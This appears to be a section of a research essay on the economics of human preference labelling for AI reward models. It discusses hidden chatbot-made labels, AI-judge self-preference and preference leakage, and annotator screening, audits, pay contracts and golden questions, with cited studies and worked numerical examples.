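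Some developers may also use an AI to clean their labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes a method in which GPT-4o scores both answers and the developer removes or flips labels based on those scores. If the dataset contained hidden AI-made labels, this method would tend to keep them and discard human labels that differ from them. The dataset would then lose good labels and keep bad ones, even if every careful annotator stayed in the job.

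### Damage that accuracy figures miss

Later experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models trained on ratings along a scale. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was 84.3% with clean ratings, 80.4% when a quarter of the ratings were random, and 75.7% when half were. Accuracy fell least on safety and more on reasoning and difficult chat.

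The same experiments included a systematic shift in the ratings, which did little harm, with accuracy staying between 80.8% and 84.6%. Not every consistent error is dangerous, since an annotator who rates every answer slightly too high still ranks them correctly. But a chatbot that prefers polished answers may change the ranking, because its error depends on how polished each answer is.

Wrong labels can shrink the gap between a reward model's scores for better and worse answers while barely lowering its accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped 0–50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models of two sizes. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a change that few buyers would notice. Flipping 16% halved the smaller model's average score gap, and flipping 33% halved the larger model's.

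Wu then had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the damaged reward models to pick the best ones. A reward model trained on the original labels graded their choices. The model trained with half the labels flipped chose no better than chance, yet its own scores rose as it got more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress. The damaged models also relied more on answer length, so even random errors may give a model an unintended preference.

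Wu's most relevant result for AI-made labels is that the damage from errors depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while flipping the easiest 30% left it largely intact. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the type of error hardly matters. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues' labels on close pairs were at worst random, while Wu reversed every label on the hardest pairs.

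People and AI are most likely to disagree about close or ambiguous pairs. When Wang and colleagues compared the original labels in HH-RLHF with GPT-4's choices, the two agreed on 95.6% of the pairs with the clearest difference in reward, but on only 54.4% of those with almost none. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also reports that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. A chatbot that consistently picks the response people like less in such pairs could do far more damage than you would expect from its overall error rate.

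Errors can lean in one direction without any AI. Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, and repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict. Filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of these majority verdicts. The less consistent half of annotators rated the prompts as less harmful than the other half did, so their errors did not cancel out.

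According to an appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the sample included only the consistent half, and for 11 when it included only the inconsistent half. The headline figure may combine both counts, in which case filtering alone changed about 11% of verdicts. The study did not examine AI use, and it does not establish whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### The case for AI-made labels

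An AI-made label may still be better than the human label it replaces, because human judgments of AI answers can be unstable. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between pairs of answers and explain their choices, but sometimes presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then called the swapped answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, "specific and accurate." Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

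Some direct evidence also favours AI feedback. Lee and colleagues reported in 2023 that openly used AI feedback matched human feedback in some tests. Gao and colleagues list error rates from several earlier papers, including 19–37% for human labels and 15–34% for AI labels on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* offers a newer comparison, which is less favourable to AI working alone. It measured how often labels from different sources agreed with the project's gold human labels:

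| Source of labels | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| AI guided by people, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People beat the AI by 6 points on objective comparisons and by 13 on subjective ones, but the combinations beat both. The gold labels came from people who could use AI tools, which probably helped the combinations. AI models have improved since 2025, so the figures in the first row are probably too low for current models.

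On factual tasks, secret AI use could make a dataset more accurate. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a tired annotator 80%, a buyer who collects one label per item gets more accurate labels from an annotator who secretly uses the chatbot. The same may be true in specialist subjects the annotator barely knows. Secret AI use is much less likely to improve labels on questions of taste or values, where the label is supposed to record what people think and a chatbot can only predict it.

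### What hidden use costs the buyer

When an annotator submits AI-made labels, the developer loses an independent second opinion, even if the labels are accurate. Suppose the developer has its own AI label for an item, and both the AI and a careful annotator are right 80% of the time. If they judge independently and agree, the label is right 94% of the time. If the annotator copied the same AI, they always agree and the label is still right only 80% of the time, so the developer has paid for a label that adds no information.

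When annotators conceal which labels came from a chatbot, the developer also loses the ability to correct the data. In the earlier example, B won 44% of the labels because 40% of them came from a chatbot that rarely chose B. A developer who knew which labels these were could set them aside and recover the true figure of 60%, or keep them for factual questions and drop them for questions of taste. A method that would have worked well with AI feedback that was marked as such may fail when the source is hidden.

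Third, developers lose an outside check on the model. They pay for human evaluation partly to catch faults that their AI systems share. If a contractor on an OpenAI project secretly consults ChatGPT, the contractor is relying on a model closely related to the one being tested. ChatGPT may share that model's faults and so fail to detect them. It may also rate the model's answers higher because they resemble its own.

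### AI judges that favour related models

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favour its own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI models answered medical questions and ranked one another's answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Even judges whose answers were among the weakest did this, and answer quality did not explain the bias.

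A judge may prefer its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard, which makes self-preference difficult to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing each judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for wrong answers from an equally capable model.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference using a task that separates it from the style and quality of written answers. They found none when the judges did not know whose work they were scoring. Judges gave higher scores to work they were told was their own and lower scores to work they were told was someone else's, whether or not this was true. Annotators who paste two unlabelled answers into a chatbot would avoid this effect, but the answers would still contain the stylistic clues that the task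 excluded.

The bias also extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers, without any model judging its own. Each family's answers got 3.4–8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The effect persisted when the researchers used human verdicts to control for answer quality. Familiarity may explain much of it, since the judges could predict text from their own family more easily.

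An average bias of 6.7 points is large compared with the differences that evaluations have to detect. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 points between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, an AI-judged leaderboard. Suppose a related chatbot favours a model by 6.7 points compared with human raters. If the chatbot produced a tenth of the supposedly human ratings, the model's result would rise by about 0.7 points. If it produced a fifth, the result would rise by about 1.3 points, enough to overtake a typical neighbour.

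These judges also changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Annotators who consult a chatbot only once will not notice this. If the chatbot tends to choose the first answer, annotators who consult it with the answers in the same order will all pass on the same error.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that was trained on its output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained smaller models on each set of answers, then asked the original three to judge the results. Their leakage score measures how much judges favour their own students, the models trained on their answers. If two judges each give their own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, the score is 20%.

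The average leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with one student model and 27.9% with another. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and LLaMA, so leakage does not affect every pair. Leakage was stronger on subjective tasks such as writing than on mathematics.

The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so they were probably not favouring them knowingly. But 82% of the time, a simple text classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini. The students had evidently picked up stylistic habits that the judges favoured.

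This makes secret AI use a problem even for developers who choose their judges carefully. A developer may avoid training on GPT-4o's output and then pick GPT-4o as a neutral judge. If annotators used GPT-4o to write their example answers, the judge is not neutral, and the developer couldn't tell from its records.

AI-made preference labels appear to cause less leakage than AI-written answers. When Li and colleagues first trained the student models on human-written text and used GPT-4o and Gemini only to choose between answers, the leakage score was 5.2%. An example answer gives the model a whole text to imitate, while a label only marks which answer to favour, so secretly AI-written examples may be the greater danger to evaluations by AI judges.

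Li and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of AI-written and human-written answers, with the AI's share set at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. Leakage rose with that share, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. The researchers knew which answers were AI-written, but training has the same effect on a model whether or not its developer knows where the data came from. Their experiment is therefore the closest available guide to the effects of secret mixing, though it used written answers rather than preference labels.

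A brief search turned up no experiment that hid AI-made labels among human preference labels and measured the effect on the trained model, though one may exist. Zhang and colleagues simulated annotators who copy a chatbot, but only to test ways of detecting them. Annotators would probably use AI most on long, difficult comparisons, so an experiment that replaced human labels at random could underestimate the damage. A realistic experiment would have to let annotators decide when to use AI.

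## Choosing annotators: tests, credentials, reputation and pay

A buyer who hired only people able and willing to judge answers for themselves would avoid most of this damage. Economists describe two ways to identify such people before work begins. In signalling, annotators show their quality by doing something that takes effort or money, such as earning a degree or writing a careful application. In screening, the buyer sets a test or offers a choice and learns about applicants from how they respond. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the first idea to Michael Spence and the second to Joseph Stiglitz, who shared the 2001 prize with Akerlof. Both methods work only if passing is easier for good annotators than for poor ones.

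### Why passing must cost poor annotators more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagines two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who can't tell them apart. Education adds nothing to their output, but y units of it cost the less productive group y in money, time and strain, and the more productive group only y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so that meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. Less productive workers won't get the education if y* is above 1, and more productive workers will if y*/2 is below 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly.

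This separation can leave everyone worse off. If the groups are equal in size and employers ignore education, all workers earn the average of 1.5. If employers require 1.5 units of education for the higher wage, the less productive workers earn 1, and the more productive ones earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them 1.25.

If education cost more and less productive workers the same, no education requirement could separate them. Employers might still demand it, as Spence shows, and everyone would get it to avoid lower pay, even though employers would learn nothing from it. Spence assumes that employers find out how productive people are after hiring them and adjust what they pay for education. A buyer of preference labels may never find out how productive its annotators are, so a useless entry requirement could last longer in this trade than in most.

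*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) analyses screening by choice. Insurers can't tell safe customers from accident-prone ones, so they offer full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low rate. Accident-prone customers choose full cover because they expect to need it, while safe customers accept partial cover to get the lower rate. Safe customers are worse off under this arrangement, since they could have had full cover at the low rate if there were no accident-prone customers.

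A buyer of feedback could offer a similar choice. In the invented market described earlier, a careful label costs the annotator $2.00 to make and an AI-made one costs $0.20. The buyer could offer one contract that pays $0.50 for any label and another that pays $2.60 for each label that passes a check. Careful labels pass 95% of the time and AI-made ones 15% of the time. After costs, careful work earns an average of $0.47 a label under the second contract, while using AI earns $0.30 under the first and an average of $0.19 under the second. Good annotators therefore choose the second contract and work carefully, while people who would need $3.00 to do careful work choose the first and use AI.

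If AI-made labels passed the check half the time, annotators who used AI would earn an average of $1.10 per label under the second contract, so everyone would choose that contract and use AI. A choice of contracts can sort annotators only if the buyer has a check that AI-made work usually fails.

### A written test before and after chatbots

Suppose a vendor asks applicants to write a page explaining which of two answers is better. Those who pass join a project worth $100 more to them than their next-best option. A good annotator can write the page in two hours, while a poor one needs eight hours of reading and redrafting to reach the same standard. Both value their time at $20 an hour. With a chatbot, either can write it in 15 minutes.

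| | Cost of passing for a good annotator | Cost of passing for a poor annotator | Who takes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $40 | $160 | Good annotators |
| With AI | $5 | $5 | Everyone |

The vendor can't fix this test by asking for three pages or setting a higher standard, because a chatbot can meet either demand almost as cheaply for poor applicants as for good ones. Good annotators who refuse to use AI still bear the $40 cost, so the test is now hardest on the most scrupulous applicants. Some of them may also fail if graders prefer the chatbot's polished prose.

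### What happened to written job applications

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this problem on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short freelance jobs. They analyzed 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application had a price and a short written proposal. They used an AI model to score most of the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the applicant had tailored them to the job. They also used the platform's click records to measure how long many applicants took to apply after opening a job post.

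Before ChatGPT's release, applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half on each application. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

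In April 2023 Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes proposals with one click. By the last months of the study, proposals written with it scored an average of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. The AI-written proposals that took longer scored lower. In the same months, a one-standard-deviation improvement in any proposal was worth only as much to employers as a price cut of about $15, and scores no longer predicted five-star work. Employers relied more on workers' reputations instead. A one-standard-deviation better reputation was worth as much as a $46 price cut, up from $28 before ChatGPT.

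Employers had little else to judge applicants by. They were getting around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated it without written proposals to estimate the effect on who gets hired. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when hiring depended more on price, much as owners of good cars do in Akerlof's market. Employers as a group were hardly worse off, because lower wages made up for hiring less able workers.

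These hiring figures come from a simulation in which proposals carry no information. Employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024, so the real shift may have been smaller. Reputation probably did little to replace the lost information, because observable characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability in the model.

Other research also suggests a partial loss of information. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, found that AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%, according to Columbia Business School. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters most but didn't win them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI,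 they placed more value on good letters written by people.

The Freelancer.com results apply most directly to vendors that choose annotators by written applications or take-home tests. They may understate the harm to buyers of feedback, who often can't judge the quality of preference labels even after delivery. Employers on Freelancer.com can often see whether a website works and rate the person who built it, so reputations there have some basis. Lower wages also do little to compensate a buyer who needs independent human judgment and gets a chatbot's.

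### What tests, credentials and identity checks reveal

A qualification test of comparisons with agreed answers is good at excluding people who guess. Suppose the test has 20 comparisons and a pass mark of 16. An applicant who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, one who is right 65% of the time has a 12% chance, and one who guesses has less than a 1% chance. But if the weaker applicants use the answers of a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, they pass as often as the 90% applicant.

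Supervision can restore the difference between stronger and weaker applicants. If half of the applicants are right 90% of the time and half 65%, the weaker half make up 11% of those who pass when nobody uses AI. If the weaker half all use the chatbot, they make up 50%. A supervisor or monitoring software has to keep AI out of the test, which is harder when applicants take it at home and can keep a phone out of the camera's view. Even a well-supervised test covers only questions with agreed answers. It can show that people understand the instructions and the subject, but not that they will report their preferences faithfully on questions of taste.

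Credentials meet Spence's condition better than written applications do. A medical degree still takes years of study, which is presumably harder for people with little aptitude for medicine. The vendor has to confirm the degree with the university, a step that former contractors say Scale AI skipped in its expert programme. Spence also notes that a characteristic can be informative for one type of job but not another. A doctor should be good at spotting a dangerous dose but may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a reply is too flattering.

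In a live interview, an applicant has to explain a choice and answer follow-up questions, which is difficult for someone who doesn't understand the subject. Interviews take skilled staff time, though, and remote applicants may read a chatbot's answers from another screen. Approval ratings take much less staff time because they come from work already done. But they record whether earlier buyers accepted the work, which is weak evidence of a worker's quality if those buyers couldn't recognise AI use. In Mechanical Turk's last years, buyers could no longer identify good workers by ratings above 98%.

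The other ways of choosing annotators depend on identity checks, even though these checks don't measure ability. A check at registration won't stop people from selling their accounts later, so vendors need to repeat it while annotators are working.

All these methods, except perhaps approval ratings, show what people can do or who they are, not how hard they will work once hired. People with credentials may even be more tempted to use AI, since saving an hour is worth more to someone who can earn $200 in that time.

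The Freelancer.com data does contain one early clue to effort, which is how long applicants spent on their applications. Hired applicants who had spent twice as long were about 3 percentage points more likely to finish the job with five stars. This was true before and after ChatGPT, even among applicants with similar prices, reputations and proposal scores. Employers could not see these times, and the clue would probably stop working if they used it, because applicants could leave the page open while they did something else. Careless people could do this as easily as careful ones.

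Unpaid tests can deter some people who plan to cheat. Someone who expects to be caught and dismissed within a week has little reason to take 20 hours of tests first. But when projects are as short as the one in *I Work in Hollywood*, honest annotators can't earn enough to make up for the unpaid hours either, and those with the best alternatives will probably be the first to refuse the tests.

### Private and shared reputation

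A buyer can also learn which workers are good by employing them and keeping records. *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* illustrates the value of such records with an invented example. Most workers in it answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and earn $1 an hour. If they err independently, a majority vote of 13 of them is right about 99% of the time. An established employer knows which individuals reach 99% accuracy alone and pays them $4 an hour. A new employer can't tell the two kinds of worker apart, whether it offers $1 or $4.

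| Employer | Hourly pay | Workers per question | Total hourly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, knows its workers | $4 | 1 | $4 |
| New, pays the usual rate | $1 | 13 | $13 |
| New, matches the established employer | $4 | 13 | $52 |

The higher offer attracts bad workers as well as good ones, so the new employer still has to pay for 13 opinions. The $52 figure is close to a worst case, because it assumes that nearly all the workers who respond are only 80% accurate. If half of them were 99% accurate, a vote of five would be enough and would cost $20. The new employer would also learn over time which workers were good. Even so, its costs would start several times higher than its rival's, and Ipeirotis thought that most new employers would give up before they caught up.

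A worker with 99% accuracy replaces 13 others, so an employer who knew this should be willing to pay up to $13 an hour. The established employer pays $4 and pockets the difference, so it has a good reason to keep its records private.

Large vendors today could be in a similar position. A vendor with years of records on thousands of annotators can offer the best ones steadier work and somewhat higher pay. Its customers get good data, while a university or small company recruiting on an open platform chooses from the people who remain. An established vendor can therefore supply good work even if the wider market has a lemons problem, and may contribute to that problem by keeping the best annotators out of the open pool.

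Shared records would help buyers without this history. Amazon's Masters qualification, which marked some Mechanical Turk workers as reliable, was a basic version. Ipeirotis called it a step in the right direction but too crude to be an effective signal. Buyers can't use a single badge to tell a worker with 95% accuracy from one with 99%, although it takes more people to replace the more accurate worker.

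The best evidence on shared reputation is about employers, whom Mechanical Turk workers rated on an independent website, Turkopticon. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov set up 36 employer accounts and gave them good ratings, bad ratings or none. Accounts with good ratings recruited workers about 50% faster than unrated accounts and twice as fast as those with bad ratings.

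They also found that when Turkopticon's servers failed, workers did much less work for little-known employers with good ratings and more for well-known ones. The public ratings evidently mattered most to good employers without an established name. Shared ratings might help careful annotators who are new to a platform in the same way, but only if the people rating them could recognise careful work.

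Vendors' private records have the same weakness. AI-generated answers often look better than human ones, so a vendor that ranks annotators by reviewers' scores may promote the people who use AI most.

### Whether higher pay improves the work

Higher pay could improve feedback by attracting better annotators or by giving current ones more to lose. It can also undermine a test. In the written-test example without AI, poor annotators stayed away because passing cost them $160 and was worth only $100. If the vendor raised pay so that passing was worth $200, they would gain $40 by studying for the test, and the test would no longer separate them from good annotators. Better-paid projects therefore need tests that cost poor annotators more to pass.

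Hassairi (2016), in *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages*, tried to separate pay's effect on selection from its effect on effort in an experiment on Mechanical Turk. Over six days, about 1,800 workers labelled sets of five pictures and marked whether each picture was suitable for a general audience. Each day, every worker got a new random rate between $0.05 and $0.50 a set. Quality was the number of suitability ratings in a set that matched the researchers' own.

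The same workers did slightly better when offered more, and workers who had accepted only higher rates did better than those who had also worked for less. Hassairi concluded that selection mattered about twice as much as incentives. Both effects were small. Doubling the pay offered was associated with an estimated 0.06 more correct ratings out of five, and doubling the lowest rate a worker accepted was associated with about 0.13 more. Workers already averaged about 4.5 out of five, so they had limited room to improve.

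In other versions of the analysis, which averaged results by day or by worker, pay had no clear effect on quality or even a negative one. Hassairi suggested that some workers might assume an employer offering unusually high pay was naive and wouldn't check the work. The selection result also depends on a rough measure of the lowest pay workers would accept. Someone who worked only on a day when the rate was $0.50 counts as unwilling to work for less, even if they would have.

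Pay had more effect on workers who went on to complete many more sets, and no clear effect on a worker's last set. This fits the view that people work carefully to protect future income, and it suggests that raising pay on a project about to end would achieve little. But the experiment predates chatbots, and all its workers got paid however well they did, so it can't show how much pay would deter AI use by people who feared losing their jobs.

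Another objection is that payment can weaken people's own interest in doing a task well. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) accept that pay can increase effort but argue that buyers rely on it too heavily. They describe a cycle in which workers lose interest, platforms pay more and tighten their controls, and workers respond by doing whatever earns the reward fastest, including using AI. Santy and colleagues recommend designing tasks that people find worthwhile, such as games, and using payment sparingly.

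Their main experimental evidence is a 1973 study of preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Some children expected a reward for drawing, some got one as a surprise and some got none. After the rewards ended, those who had expected one spent less of their free time drawing than the others. The drawings they had made for the reward were also slightly worse. One explanation is that the children came to think of drawing as something they did for the reward. Another is that people feel less free when others use rewards to control what they do.

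Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where people write a great deal of valuable text without pay. But Wikipedia's editors choose their subjects, while a developer needs judgments on particular pairs of answers, many of them dull. Few annotators would enjoy comparing these, so payment has less enjoyment to reduce than the children's rewards did in the drawing study. That study also measured interest mainly after the rewards had stopped, whereas annotators keep getting paid.

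The argument is more persuasive for experts who find the work interesting, such as mathematicians writing problems that an AI can't solve. A vendor that pays them by the piece and monitors their screens may lead them to treat an enjoyable puzzle as a quota to fill. Letting annotators choose their subjects might preserve more of that interest, but labels on questions of taste would over-represent the people drawn to each subject.

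## Spot audits and payment rules

Entrance tests can't stop a capable annotator from using AI later, so buyers also have to check finished work. Because checking every label would cost about as much as making it again, buyers use spot audits, in which they check a sample of each annotator's work and tie pay or continued employment to the results.

### How large the penalty has to be

In the invented market described earlier, a careful label costs the annotator $2.00 in time and effort and an AI-made one costs $0.20, so using AI saves $1.80 a label. Suppose the buyer audits 5% of labels, and the audits flag 60% of the AI-made ones and, by mistake, 2% of the honest ones. Using AI then raises the chance of a flag on any one label from 0.1% to 3%. For that added risk to outweigh the saving, the penalty must be at least

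1.80 / [0.05 × (0.60 − 0.02)] = about $62

Honest annotators sometimes pay this penalty too. It costs them an average of 6 cents a label (0.05 × 0.02 × $62), or about an eighth of the $0.50 they earn on each label at a price of $2.50.

If the buyer audits half as many labels, the penalty has to double. The average cost to honest annotators stays the same, since they pay the penalty half as often but lose twice as much each time. That cost depends on how accurate the audits are:

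| AI-made labels that an audit flags | Honest labels that it flags | Penalty needed if the buyer audits 5% of labels | Average cost to an honest annotator per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | $62 | $0.06 |
| 60% | 10% | $72 | $0.36 |
| 20% | 2% | $200 | $0.20 |
| 20% | 10% | $360 | $1.80 |

In the last row, honest annotators lose more than three times what they earn, so they would leave.

### Dismissal as the penalty

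Few people would accept a $62 fine on a task that pays $2.50, but a buyer can impose a similar loss by ending the job. A dismissed annotator loses the net $0.50 they would have earned on each future label, which is enough to deter AI use if they expect to do about 130 more labels. If the buyer pays $4.00 per label, the annotator nets $2.00 on each, and about 32 more labels are enough. Higher pay can therefore reduce AI use if the buyer also audits.

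This threat weakens as a project nears its end, so the buyer could hold back some of the pay until the last label is submitted. But people who have seen projects end without notice may not trust the buyer to pay it.

Dismissing people at the first flag is harsh on honest annotators, who have a 63% chance of at least one false flag over 1,000 labels. If the buyer waits for three flags, the chance of a wrongful dismissal falls to 8%, but someone who always uses AI then lasts for about 100 labels instead of 33. These figures assume that false flags fall at random. In practice, some honest people work in ways that look suspicious and would be flagged repeatedly.

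### Expert checks and repeated questions

An audit must detect careless work, which is difficult when a preference label has no right answer. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues assume that annotators take care over a share η of their items and label the rest at random. Annotators choose η, which the buyer then has to estimate.

One way to audit annotators is to have an expert, such as a senior annotator, label a sample of the same items and count how often the two agree. The chance of agreement on an item is (1 + cη)/2, where η is the annotator's level of care, from 0 for a coin-flipper to 1 for someone fully careful, and c measures how strongly the expert and careful annotators lean towards the same answer. If both independently choose answer A 90% of the time, c is 0.64, so a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert on 82% of items and a coin-flipper on 50%. If both choose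 A only 60% of the time, c is 0.04, and a fully careful annotator agrees on only 52%.

Liu and colleagues propose a self-consistency check instead. The buyer slips some items in twice and counts how often the annotator gives the same answer both times. This compares annotators only with themselves, so it does not penalize unusual tastes. The chance of a match is (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2, where δ (delta) is the share of careful judgments that amount to a guess the second time.

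The next table applies these formulas to a buyer who wants to distinguish an annotator who is careful on every item from one who is careful on 80% of items, with a 5% risk of mistaking either for the other. The last column uses a standard approximation.

| Check | Agreement with full care | Agreement with 80% care | Checked items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, opinion split 90–10 | 82% | 76% | about 440 |
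| Expert, opinion split 60–40 | 52.0% | 51.6% | about 170,000 |
| Self-consistency, δ = 10% | 95% | 86% | about 110 |

Self-consistency checks need fewer items than expert checks when 1 − δ exceeds c, which is likely when the comparisons are close. Expert checks can do better when the answers differ clearly and the expert judges them as the annotators do.

Liu and colleagues also calculated the fewest checks any expert would need on real data, even one who knew exactly how people's preferences were split. The minimum was 100–500 items per annotator on three datasets full of close comparisons, and far lower on a fourth, where most preferences were clear. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week and the buyer assesses them weekly, a few hundred checks each time would be so expensive that the buyer could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to check the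 experts.

The case for self-consistency checks depends on δ being small, and it may not be. People rarely noticed when Wu secretly swapped their choices, which suggests that many honest preferences are weakly held. If δ were 50%, a fully careful annotator would match their earlier answers only 75% of the time. The model also assumes that careless people answer at random, but someone who always picks the longer answer would pass every self-consistency check without reading either answer.

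### A bonus or pay in proportion to quality

Liu and colleagues then compare two simple ways to base pay on a check. Under a bonus contract, annotators get a base payment plus a fixed bonus if they pass. Under a linear contract, pay rises in proportion to the share of checked items that pass. They compare both with an ideal buyer who can see η directly and so pays for exactly the right amount of care. A real buyer does somewhat worse, but the shortfall shrinks as the number of checked items, n, grows, in proportion to 1/n under linear pay and 1/√(n log n) under the bonus. Going from 100 checked items to 10,000 therefore cuts the shortfall to 1% of its earlier size under linear pay, but only to about 7% under the bonus.

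The shortfall arises because careful annotators can have bad luck in an audit, and risk-averse people want extra pay for accepting that risk. Under linear pay, luck averages out over the n checked items, so the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/n, and the extra pay falls with it.

Annotators working for a bonus still run some risk of failing a long test. The test should almost never fail someone whose work is well above the pass mark, but they have little reason to stay there. Extra care earns them money only if it turns a fail into a pass. As the test gets longer, luck matters less, so they can save effort by working closer to the pass mark. They stop when easing off further would lose them as much in expected bonus as it saved in effort. In the model, this point is only about √(log n) standard deviations above the pass mark, and someone there still fails with a probability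 of around 1/√(n log n).

Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n, because a very small drop in care is hard to detect under any rule. If annotators could choose only between a few fixed levels of care, they couldn't reduce their care gradually, and the shortfall under a bonus would shrink exponentially. Annotators either use a chatbot on a given label or don't, but they can choose how many labels to use it on, so the slower rates seem more realistic.

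These rates describe large samples and don't show a practical drawback of linear pay. Suppose careful labels pass a check 95% of the time, random ones pass 50% of the time, and carelessness saves an annotator $1.80 per label. A pass must then pay $4.00 more than a fail (1.80/0.45). If failed labels earn nothing, careful annotators earn an average of $3.80 per label, which is more than the $3.00 a careful label is worth to the buyer in the invented market. To bring average pay down to $2.50, the buyer would have to charge annotators $1.30 for each failed label. A bonus for passing at least 90 of 100 such checks avoids this, because a careful annotator would earn it about 99% of the time and one who labels at random practically never would.

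### Choosing and testing golden questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, find the same rate for bonuses on other kinds of work, including written answers. They point out that a bonus gives the buyer clearer control than linear pay because annotators must stay close to a stated standard. Their test uses golden questions, tasks with known answers hidden among the ordinary ones.

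Their theory suggests two criteria for a good golden question. Nearly all careful annotators should give the same answer, because when they disagree, a "wrong" answer reveals little about effort. The question should also have the same format as the ordinary tasks, or annotators will recognise it and be careful only on golden questions.

To find such questions cheaply, the buyer has a reward model score both answers in each pair and keeps the pairs on which the model is most certain. For most of the six datasets in the paper, the model's choice matched the recorded preference on over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. Experts can then remove any doubtful pairs. The paper recommends between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, because annotators can cheat more easily when there are only a few.

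The researchers tried this on Prolific with 90 annotators, who each compared nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 annotators, the golden questions were ordinary-looking pairs chosen by the method above. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line identifying each as an attention check and telling them which response to select. The remaining seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy on them.

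| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the two groups better by about four percentage points, but this could easily be chance, since with seven questions per person a single mistake changes someone's accuracy by 14 points. The comparison may also have been unfair to the explicit instructions. The response they specified was chosen at random, so it was sometimes the less safe one, and a conscientious annotator might have refused to select it. Every participant could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful.

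### Why copied answers pass

A test of 20 golden questions with a pass mark of 17 works very well against guessing. It works badly against AI:

| Annotator | Accuracy | Chance of getting at least 17 right | Chance of getting at least 19 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Judges carefully | 90% | 87% | 39% |
| Copies an AI model | 95% | 98% | 74% |

Raising the pass mark to 19 excludes most careful annotators and keeps most of those who copy. With a pass mark of 17, careful annotators fail 13% of the time and those who copy fail 2%. Because those who copy fail less often, the difference in failure rates used in the deterrence formula is negative, and no penalty for failing can make copying unattractive. A larger penalty would only give honest annotators more reason to start using AI.

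Liu and colleagues' method of choosing golden questions makes this worse. They pick the questions on which a reward model is most confident, and a chatbot will probably give the same answers as the reward model. Its accuracy on them could well be above the 95% in the table.

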